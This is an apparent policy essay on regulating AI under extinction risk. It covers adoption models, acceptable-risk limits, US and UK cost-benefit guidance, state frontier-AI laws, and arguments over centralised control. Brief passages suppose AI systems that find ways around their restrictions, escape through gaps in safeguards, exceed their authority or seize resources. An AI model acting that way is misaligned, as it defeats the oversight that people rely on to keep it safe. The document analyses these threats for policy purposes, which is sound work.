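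Acemoglu and Lensman's most surprising result is that faster progress can justify slower adoption. If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and the damage keeps growing after the disaster.

This result depends heavily on the discount rate, which they set at 4%. When damage grows at 3.8% a year, discounting at 4% barely reduces it, and the present value of the lasting harm is 500 times the first year's harm. As growth approaches 4%, that multiple rises without limit and the best level of adoption falls to zero. With a discount rate of 6% and everything else unchanged, full adoption comes after about 24 years with fast progress and 31 years with slow progress, so the surprising result reverses. The model has no infinite loss, but the 60-year wait it recommends results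 from a loss that is close to unbounded.

Gradual adoption also requires an initial probability. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk from an expert survey, to allow for lesser disasters. With slow progress and a 4% discount rate, full adoption would then take about 43 years. Starting at 2% would shorten that to 14 years, and starting at 0.2% would shorten it to less than three.

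The testing rule provides evidence about safety in weeks that would take decades to gather by waiting. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new system is dangerous, and the tests would catch half of all dangerous systems. If the system passes, the chance falls to about 0.5%. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, it takes about 14 years without a disaster to reduce a 1% chance that much. They also show that a government can improve on free adoption with a "regulatory sandbox", which lets the least dangerous sectors use the technology at once and makes the others wait. This suggests that a testing rule could also vary by use, beginning with uses such as critical infrastructure and becoming lighter as evidence of safety builds up.

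But learning by waiting is a weaker strategy against extinction. In the model, people survive the disaster, and each year without one is evidence that the technology is safe. If AI becomes dangerous only after it passes some level of ability, the years without disaster before then are little evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology, but accept that people might learn more by using it early. In that case, a few early trials could be safer than a long wait.

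Long delays and unclear rules also do harm. Gans (2024), who also studies how fast people should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. A testing rule with vague standards might similarly discourage useful work, including work on safety.

### Agreeing on a limit in advance

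Physicists have already argued about how small a risk of destroying the world has to be to be acceptable. Around 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people feared that it might produce "killer strangelets", particles of a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert everything they touched into more of the same until they consumed the Earth. Theory gave strong reasons to think this impossible. Two groups of physicists also used evidence from nature to calculate upper limits on the risk, because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. One group used the Moon's survival for 4.5 billion years, and the other used the rate at which stars explode.

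The second group put the risk over the collider's ten-year life below 2 in 100 million and called this a safe and stringent limit. Kent (2003) disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. With 6 billion people alive, this limit allows up to 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The first group had described a limit of one in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error, but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

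Kent compared these limits with British policy on radioactive waste, which he reads as forbidding more than a one-in-a-million annual risk of killing about five people. If killing 6 billion people is at least proportionally worse, the limit for destroying the world should be about 10^−15 a year. Counting future generations over the next billion years would lower it to about 10^−22.

Kent's limits are far stricter than anything in the debate about AI. An extinction risk of 0.01% over a century is about one in a million a year, a billion times his limit of 10^−15. An AI developer would fail this standard on almost any published estimate, so it wouldn't matter whether the risk was 0.01% or 10%. But the standard leaves out the benefits. Kent calls this a partially fair criticism, and accepts that a small chance of a discovery that saves many lives could offset a small chance of catastrophe. That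 allowance would be much larger for AI than for a physics experiment.

Some physicists suggested that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which Kent puts at about one in a billion a year. Kent was not persuaded, since the fact that everyone will die of something doesn't excuse a factory that kills 10,000 people a year.

Testers could not show that an AI system meets any of these limits. To be 95% confident that something happens less than once in a million trials, they need about 3 million independent trials in which it never happens. The physicists could treat the Moon's long history as an enormous number of trials, but there is no such natural record for AI. Testers can still set limits on lesser failures. If a rule allowed an agent to exceed its authority in no more than one test in 10,000, about 30,000 runs without a violation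 would be enough, provided that the tests resembled real use and the agent behaved the same way in both.

Kent's advice about procedure is easier to follow than his numbers. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits well before an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to join the debate. He cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, suggested Compton had made up the figure on the spot. Under the testing rule, the government would publish the pass mark before developers submitted their systems, and the developers wouldn't choose the testers.

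The collider dispute also shows how much depends on which side has the burden of proof. That side usually loses when the evidence is as thin as it is for AI. Kent starts from the worst risk that the evidence allows and expects the people running the experiment to show that it is acceptable, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect the people who want restrictions to show that the risk is high.

### What official guidance says

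Circular A-4 is the main guidance on cost-benefit analysis for US regulators. The Office of Management and Budget issued it in 2003 and replaced it with a longer version in November 2023. An executive order (Federal Register, 2025) required the office to revoke the new version and restore the old one. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft of the 2023 version, confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the 2003 text applies again. He thinks it is still useful but could have been improved.

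Agencies can still use break-even analysis after the change. The 2003 circular recommends it, under the name "threshold analysis", when agencies can't quantify important benefits or costs. The 2023 version also discussed catastrophes for which an agency can estimate the consequences but not the change in probability. Neither version set a probability below which regulators should ignore a catastrophe. An agency proposing the testing rule could therefore report that the rule breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 3 in a million, and explain in words why it expects the rule to achieve that.

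Restoring the old circular makes the test harder to pass if the catastrophe is far away, because the 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the final 2023 version had a default of 2%. Suppose the testing rule removes 1% of the risk, its costs come now, and the catastrophe would come in 30 years. The break-even risk is then 0.05% at a discount rate of 2%, 0.07% at 3% and 0.22% at 7%. Cordes thought the draft's 1.7% rate was falsely precise and probably too low, and suggested 3%, with alternatives from 2% up to 4% or 5%.

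The 2003 circular also tells agencies to focus on benefits and costs to people in the United States and to report any others separately. The $3,400 trillion figure already counts only U.S. deaths. Counting the deaths of all 8 billion people at the same rate would let the testing rule break even with a risk reduction about 1/24 as large.

The executive order may be a bigger obstacle than the circular. An agency that issues a new regulation has to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal, and since the 2026 fiscal year each agency has had a limit on the total cost of its regulations. The limit doesn't take benefits into account, so a rule could pass a cost-benefit test easily and still put the agency over its limit. The order exempts regulations issued for national security and homeland security functions and allows waivers, so a rule about dangerous AI might be exempt or receive a waiver.

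The UK Treasury's Green Book guides the appraisal of public spending and policy. It recommends calculating switching values, the levels at which an uncertain figure would change which option is best. For the testing rule, this calculation is the same as break-even analysis. Analysts also have to describe significant effects that they can't express in money.

The Green Book includes an allowance for catastrophe in its discount rate. As Cordes explains, the British rate of 3.5% combines 2 percentage points for expected economic growth with 1.5 points for time preference. In the 2022 edition, 1 point of the time preference component covers the risk of events so devastating that they would wipe out the benefits of a policy. If that risk were 1% every year, the chance of at least one such event in a century would be 63%. The allowance is a rough figure for many kinds of disaster, and its only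 effect is to give later benefits less weight. If a policy made a catastrophe less likely, analysts would have to estimate that reduction separately to count it as a benefit.

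## Whether extreme stakes displace incremental policy

The testing rule is an incremental measure, a limited step that a legislature can revise later, and it passes a cost-benefit test under most published estimates of the risk. Critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings crowd out even measures that pass such a test. Some worry that huge losses make every smaller benefit look trivial. Others worry that the warnings divert attention, money and political support, or that people who fear extinction dismiss partial measures as useless. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false.

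### Ten thousand lives or one in a million

Suppose a law on medical software would certainly save 10,000 lives, while a reporting rule for AI developers would lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the reporting rule saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the medical law is better. If extinction would also prevent 10^16 future lives, the reporting rule saves 10 billion lives in expectation, a million times as many as the medical law.

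The ranking changes well before the number of lives at stake becomes astronomical. The two measures tie at 10 billion lives, so an analyst who counts just over 2 billion future people in addition to the 8 billion now alive will prefer the reporting rule. With 10^16 future lives, the rule outranks any policy that helps only people now alive, even one that saves all of them from some other cause of death.

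Both measures are incremental, however. Assigning an astronomical loss to extinction displaces policies that do nothing to prevent it, whatever their size, and favours even the smallest step that lowers the risk. Supporters of the medical law could multiply its apparent value a thousandfold by claiming that it also lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Nobody could check that claim, so ranking policies this way would give people an incentive to make it.

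A lower-ranked measure can also be worth adopting. If each measure costs $20 billion and a life is worth $10 million, the medical law brings $100 billion in benefits, and the reporting rule brings $80 billion even if only people now alive are counted. A government should adopt both. It has to choose between them only if it is short of money, staff or legislative time.

### Public concern

A 2023 Nature editorial urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks, according to the reply *Big bang, low bar*. A Scientific American essay accuses AI companies of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios.

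*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits this complaint into two claims, that talk of extinction causes something, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that this effect draws effort away from present harms. The paper gives reasons to doubt both. The success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction, and companies have reason to worry about present harms that damage their brands. However, the paper accepts that technology executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation.

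The best direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from the United Kingdom and the rest from the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either AI causing a catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

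Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. A dash means the paper doesn't report that result.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
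| AI can cause an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, and in February also more convinced that AI can cause present harms. These three results (both in the top row, and the February figure in the second) remained significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after correction. It didn't reappear in June, when the margin of error was about 0.3 points. The May and June results average to a fall of roughly 0.15 on a ten-point scale, so the experiments make a large distraction unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

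Participants could rate every danger highly, but a legislature can't spend the same day on two bills. Reading five headlines once also differs from following months of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about petitions, AI policies and the importance of other social issues, which would be better evidence of political support, but the paper's main text doesn't report those answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, concludes that the experiments count against a simple distraction effect on individuals and leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

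A later study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), did force people to choose. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages about AI each time, from a set of 18. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. This shows which messages persuade people, but not whether hearing about extinction makes them care less about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners looking for ways to build support for regulation.

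They add that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of prominent extinction warnings and rose only in August 2025, after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. On that evidence, the warnings had not made the public interested in regulation, so there was little interest for them to divert. Both studies predate the extinction warning by Anthropic researchers in September 2026, which may have changed this.

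### Money and legislators' time

Funding data are too patchy to show whether concern about extreme risks draws money away from present harms. In November 2023, months after hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on extinction risk, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work focused on AI's present harms. Nobody knows how much they would have given without the warnings. No yearly series appears to compare what funders spend on present harms with what they spend on catastrophic risk.

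There is slightly more evidence about legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Two hearings were about present concerns, namely the future of journalism and election deepfakes. Leach did not measure how much time senators spent on extinction. She mainly found that most witnesses represented the technology industry and that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. If present harms got too little attention at these hearings, the choice of witnesses is at least as plausible a cause as fear of extinction.

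State legislatures have passed far more laws about present harms than about catastrophes. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 state AI laws in 2025, up from 99 the year before. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen 2026) counts 109 more by 1 July 2026. Fourteen of these regulate companion chatbots, and at least six restrict how health insurers use AI. Brennen lists no new law on the safety of the most advanced models in that period, apart from whistleblower protections in Connecticut. Illinois passed a safety law for these models a few days later.

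Brennen does report a near-total collapse of one kind of law on present harms, broad protections against algorithmic discrimination, including a 2024 Colorado law that legislators scaled back before it had achieved much. Federal pressure is a more likely explanation than crowding out, though crowding out would look the same. President Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that are not "minimally burdensome", and Brennen thinks federal pressure may have shifted states towards subjects that the administration had marked as acceptable, such as child safety.

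Governments have also been able to shift attention away from existential risk. Brookings notes that the 2025 AI summit in Paris focused on it less than the 2023 and 2024 summits did, and welcomes the change, arguing that resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent.

The feud between people who fear extinction from AI and people who work on AI fairness may do more harm than either group's message. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* argues that both groups want regulation, but that their feud has prevented a united front in Washington. Those who work on fairness dismiss extinction as hype, and many who fear extinction play down present harms. A legislator who opposes both groups can then quote each group against the other.

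### How risk falls with effort

Someone who fears extinction could still reject an audit duty as insufficient. Whether that is reasonable depends on how risk falls with each added safety measure. The table compares two possibilities for a programme of five measures, starting from a 10% risk of extinction.

| Measures adopted | Each removes a fifth of the remaining risk | Only the full set works |
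|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 8% | 10% |
| Two | 6.4% | 10% |
| Three | 5.1% | 10% |
| Four | 4.1% | 10% |
| Five | 3.3% | 1% |

If each measure removes some risk by itself, the first lowers it by two percentage points and the fifth by only 0.8. A government should then start with whatever removes the most risk per dollar, and it gains something even if it stops early. If only the full set works, money spent on the first four measures is wasted unless the fifth follows.

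People rarely know whether the first measure lowers the risk by itself or only the full set works, and a small chance that it works by itself is enough to make it worthwhile. Suppose someone is 90% sure that only the full set works, and that otherwise the first measure lowers the risk by two percentage points. On average, it then lowers the risk by 0.2 points, which is worth $6.8 trillion if the deaths of all Americans are counted as a loss of $3,400 trillion. Uncertainty about how many measures are needed has a similar effect. If the number needed to bring the risk down from 10% to 1% is equally likely to be anything from one to five, each measure has a one-in-five chance of being the one that does so, and lowers the risk by 1.8 points on average.

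To reject a cheap partial measure, a person therefore has to be almost certain it is useless, or believe it makes a full solution less likely. This could happen if voters thought Congress had dealt with the problem, or if companies cited their audits to oppose stricter rules. For the person who is 90% sure, the partial measure does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of adopting the rest by more than about two percentage points. If it makes the rest more likely, by training inspectors or revealing how often systems fail, it is worth much more than 0.2 points.

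Nobody has measured whether extreme stakes displace incremental policy on AI. The state laws offer an example on each side. Illinois adopted California's approach a year later and added yearly audits, so a first step did lead to a second. New York legislators passed an audit requirement but lost it in negotiations.

The case for expecting all-or-nothing results is strongest for a system that looks for ways around its restrictions. If such a system could escape through any of five gaps, closing four would still leave it the fifth. Closing the same four would prevent most ordinary accidents, because nothing steers them toward the gap that remains. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* reports Anthropic's view that as models become more capable, they get better at reaching a goal in ways people didn't expect, often by doing something nobody had thought to forbid. That supports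 the all-or-nothing view of very capable systems. But extra barriers can still help, because each attempt to get around one gives people another chance to notice it.

Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to the all-or-nothing view. Other people who warn of catastrophe support partial measures. GZERO Media reports that after Hubinger and another Anthropic employee issued their warnings in September 2026, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Leigh likewise recommended testing and monitoring in a lecture on extinction. These examples show that people who fear extinction need not reject small steps, but they don't show how many do. An AI company also has a commercial reason to prefer measures that let development continue.

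### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The shape of the curve depends partly on what kind of catastrophe people expect. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and large, such as a superintelligent system taking control of the world's resources to pursue its goal. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

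Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario in which several problems together cause a collapse that none of them could have caused alone. Manipulation, insecure systems, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations have already weakened institutions when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets collapse because AI trading has made them unstable, and years of deepfakes have left people too distrustful to cooperate. Governments are busy with their own crises, regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation breaks down.

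If this account is right, small measures help before anyone knows exactly where the breaking point is. A law that makes power grids harder to attack or limits political manipulation removes one of the strains, any of which might be the one that matters. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they learn, much as financial regulators watch for risks that spread between banks. She would combine this network with central oversight of decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

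The distinction weakens the claim that worrying about extinction means neglecting present harms, because some present harms may be early stages of the catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related argument that existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. But neither paper estimates how large these effects are. Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how a collapse could happen, and she acknowledges that researchers still need to model it and find reliable warning signs.

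It would be a mistake to justify every law on present harms by its effect on extinction risk. Biased hiring software hurts the people it rejects, and a legislature can act on that without deciding whether the software brings civilisation closer to collapse. Defending a law against such software mainly as a way to prevent extinction would replace a harm that people can document with a much more speculative one.

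### What the states enacted

The state laws on catastrophic AI risk from 2025 and 2026 are quite limited. If concern about catastrophe displaced incremental policy, we would expect sweeping laws, or bills that failed because their supporters held out for more. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to publish their plans for dealing with catastrophic risks (Fortune, 2025). It also sets up incident reporting and protects whistleblowers. According to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly.

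New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says that the state first passed an audit requirement like Illinois's, but that it disappeared after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. (WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, describes the New York law as still requiring a single audit.) On this account, the pressure that weakened the incremental measure came from companies that wanted less regulation, not from people who wanted more.

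Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, these developers must have outside auditors check every year whether they follow their own safety plans. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

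OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI had opposed similar bills before, but Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* reports that it now saw a way for a few large states to set a standard for the whole country. One standard is easier to follow than fifty, so OpenAI would have a business reason to support the law even if nobody feared extinction.

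Later in 2026 California added two laws on outside checks of AI. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. Gizmodo describes both as approved by the industry. SB 813 is one of the mildest measures, yet its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, came closer than the other politicians to citing extinction. CIO Dive reports that he called for more oversight as the public learns of AI's potential risks to humanity. His office also gave more ordinary reasons, including a recommendation from the governor's expert panel and inaction in Washington.

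The California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws are explicitly about catastrophic risk, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds their definitions virtually identical. But they set the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction. Value the Markets' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* gives California's threshold as $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. Extinction would kill about 160 million times as many people as the 50 in that threshold. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) quotes Governor Pritzker on "guardrails for responsible innovation and growth".

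Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify a modest AI law without any extreme stakes. If audits cost AI companies a total of $10 million a year, they would pay for themselves by preventing one $1 billion disaster a century. Legislators can therefore support the audits whether they believe in a 10% risk of extinction or think the idea is absurd.

The laws are good evidence that concern about catastrophe can lead to incremental policy. They are weaker evidence that such concern never hinders it, because a list of enacted laws leaves out any bill that failed when its supporters demanded more. Axios reports that there is still no mandatory federal framework, which it attributes to the slow pace of politics and the fear of falling behind China. It also reports that Congress is considering several narrower bills alongside a permanent ban on superintelligence.

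### Harms that the safety laws leave out

Critics who say that lawmakers neglect present harms have a stronger case when they point to what the catastrophe laws cover. The Illinois audits don't help a patient whose insurer uses faulty software to refuse treatment, because the software probably falls far below the computing threshold and one wrongful refusal is far too small a harm to count as a catastrophe. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for AI governance make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

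Some critics argue that even people who want to reduce existential risk should put present harms first. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* says that researchers can reduce this risk by working on tangible problems, such as the use of facial recognition to restrict people's freedom, without making extinction a global priority. This is plausible when the same fault causes both small and large harms, but less so for dangers that appear only in systems much more capable than today's, because work on facial recognition may teach people little about controlling such systems.

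Attention to AI could also displace work on other catastrophes. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, points out that if people fear AI will help someone create a deadly virus, the direct danger is the virus. Anyone who takes that danger seriously should therefore want better public health institutions and legal penalties for making such viruses, with or without AI. This is a good objection to policy limited to AI companies, but not to extinction arguments in general. Most of the spending in Shulman and Thornley's package, for instance, goes to dangers other than AI.

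Audits and incident reports can serve people on both sides of this dispute if legislators define them broadly enough. An auditor who tests whether an AI agent stays within its authority learns something about both bank fraud and loss of control. From reports of minor failures, regulators would learn which problems are common, and might detect the build-up of harms that worries Kasirzadeh. A duty to report only incidents that threaten 50 lives or $1 billion would miss nearly all of this information. A lower threshold would give companies more reports to file and officials more to read, but legislators could limit this work by requiring full investigations only for serious incidents and a brief record of the rest.

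## Whether extreme stakes favour centralised control

An audit duty leaves many companies developing AI. Some people who fear extinction see that as the danger, and want a single authority to control who builds advanced AI. They argue that one failure anywhere could kill everyone, and that every additional independent developer adds another chance of such a failure. They conclude that safety requires control over all developers, which only a central authority could provide. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) lists the candidates for that role: a government, a "safety conscious" lab, or an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably serves human interests.

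### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (moderately harmful ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people first leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

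Bostrom's main example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. One bomb wouldn't end civilisation, but among billions of people, hundreds would each destroy a city. Other civilisation-destroying technologies might give powerful states an incentive to strike first, or millions of people an incentive to do a little damage each. In a note, Bostrom mentions AI as a possible case. The leading developer in a race to build superintelligence may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who takes greater risks.

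Bostrom doubts that milder remedies would be enough. Suppose a million people would misuse a new technology, and the number of them needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to be of any order of magnitude from one to a million. Halving the number of dangerous people helps only if the number needed is between 500,000 and a million. That range covers 0.3 of the six orders of magnitude, so halving their number removes only 5% of the risk.

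General protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings for signs of an attack. Every state would have to take part, because a plague released in one country could kill billions elsewhere. Bostrom estimates that the whole system would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the tags cost about $140 per person a year.

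This argument doesn't need an infinite or astronomical loss. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% is 1.2 billion people, and their deaths would be a loss of $12,000 trillion if the US figure of $10 million per life applied worldwide. The tags would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, so they would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of such an event by about 0.01 percentage points. This calculation leaves out the main objections, which are the loss of privacy and the danger of tyranny.

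Bostrom acknowledges that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, the government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't judge whether its benefits outweigh this danger, and suggests starting with partial measures such as background checks in some biology labs and better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

The economist Robin Hanson questions the premise that small groups are becoming able to do more harm. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see data showing this. He also worries that reasoning about the future from very unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law.

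### Ten developers or one

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all ten avoid it is 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so their combined risk is 9.6%. If one central project with the same individual risk replaces them, the total risk falls to 1%.

But the authority that runs the project might also govern badly or abuse its power. Let *c* be the chance that this leads to an equally bad catastrophe. The total risk under central control is then

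1 − 0.99 × (1 − *c*),

which is higher than 9.6% if *c* is above 8.6%. The table gives the same threshold for other numbers of developers.

| Developers replaced | Combined risk at 1% each | Central control is riskier if *c* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 63.0% |

The case for central control is therefore much stronger if a hundred groups can build dangerous AI than if only five can. It is weaker if developers use similar methods and data, because their failures are not fully independent. If half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a flaw they all share, ten developers pose a combined risk of 5.4%, and the threshold for *c* falls to 4.4%.

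If tyranny would be as bad as extinction, making both losses a thousand times larger doesn't change which option is better in this calculation. Extreme stakes favour central control only if people think extinction would be much worse than tyranny. If tyranny is half as bad as extinction, central control is the worse choice only when *c* exceeds 17%. If tyranny is less than about 8% as bad, central control is better than having ten developers even if it is certain to lead to tyranny.

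People who give extinction an astronomical weight because of future generations can easily conclude that centralised control is justified. However, a permanent tyranny would harm the same future generations, and would itself be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who counts trillions of future lives when weighing extinction, but only the present population when weighing tyranny, is assuming the conclusion.

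Nobody has measured *c* either. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, points out that almost 6 billion people already live in countries without free and fair elections. The historical record may also understate the risk. A LessWrong post, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, explains that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who could refuse orders and officials who could delay them. AI agents could be far more loyal. An 8.6% chance of disastrous failure or abuse is plausible for an authority with the only advanced AI in the world.

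The claim that control must cover everyone is also too strong. If six of the ten developers adopt a measure that halves their risk and the other four refuse, the combined risk falls from 9.6% to 6.8%, which saves more than 200 million lives in expectation. The benefit disappears only if the four respond by taking enough extra risk to raise each one's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to above 1.7%.

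### Weakest links and best shots

Economists distinguish public goods by whose contribution matters most. Jack Hirshleifer gave the example of an island where each resident builds the sea wall along his own land. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so everyone's safety depends on whoever builds least. This makes flood protection on the island a weakest-link good. With a best-shot good, such as the discovery of a vaccine, one success is enough for everyone.

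The calculation for ten developers treats AI safety as a weakest-link good. For a best-shot good, the same arithmetic favours having many independent groups. If ten research groups each have an independent 10% chance of finding a reliable way to control advanced AI, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A single central programme would need a 65% chance of success to do as well, which it might have if the research needs more computing power than any of the groups can afford.

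A discovery protects everyone only if every dangerous developer uses it, so the weakest link still matters. But a government can deal with a weak link without taking over the work. On Hirshleifer's island, it could let residents build their own stretches of the wall, set a minimum height and inspect each stretch. A security standard for AI developers would work the same way, and the government could also fund many competing research groups.

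### The danger of concentrated power

Jeremy Howard of the AI research group fast.ai thinks central control could itself cause the catastrophe. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for developers of the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether a pen, a computer or an AI model, will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a restricted service.

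The few people with full access would then have far more power than everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. Rivals would have a strong reason to gain control of the company or the licensing board, or to steal the model, which is only a collection of numbers that anyone can copy. Howard thinks the struggle could destroy society. He adds that strict enforcement would require surveillance of personal computers, because people could connect many of them to train a large model.

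Howard argues that if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society, licensing is unnecessary but does limited damage. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, he argues, licensing gives it to a small elite. His case against licensing therefore relies on extreme stakes too. He believes *c* in the calculation above is high.

He would regulate how people use AI. Anyone who did harm with it would be liable, and anyone who connected it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this and, in some cases, pass an audit first. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) similarly argues that the greatest risks from a technology have come from the people who control it.

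The weak point in Howard's argument is the claim that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Developers run their models during training and testing, when agents may already take unauthorised actions like those disclosed in 2026. Liability is also little help if the first serious misuse kills everyone who could sue.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience over nonproliferation. Nonproliferation restricts who can obtain powerful AI, while resilience is society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and makes society brittle, because if everyone depends on a few providers, a flaw in one of them affects many people. Defences downstream of the model can often work better. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether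 the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords, but an email provider can still block the fraud.

Resilience works well against harms that start small, because people can learn from them and adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to do so. Someone who expects a sudden, decisive failure will find this argument much less persuasive, because if the failure caused extinction, there would be no chance to recover.

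### Making attacks harder

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make such a failure less likely without a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't concentrate power, such as air filters, secure software and AI assistants that warn their users about manipulation. Bostrom also wants protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones, but thinks this can't solve the problem if attack keeps its advantage.

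*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) applies the idea to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which a superintelligent AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin estimates that cleaner air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by 3, and stronger immune defences by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

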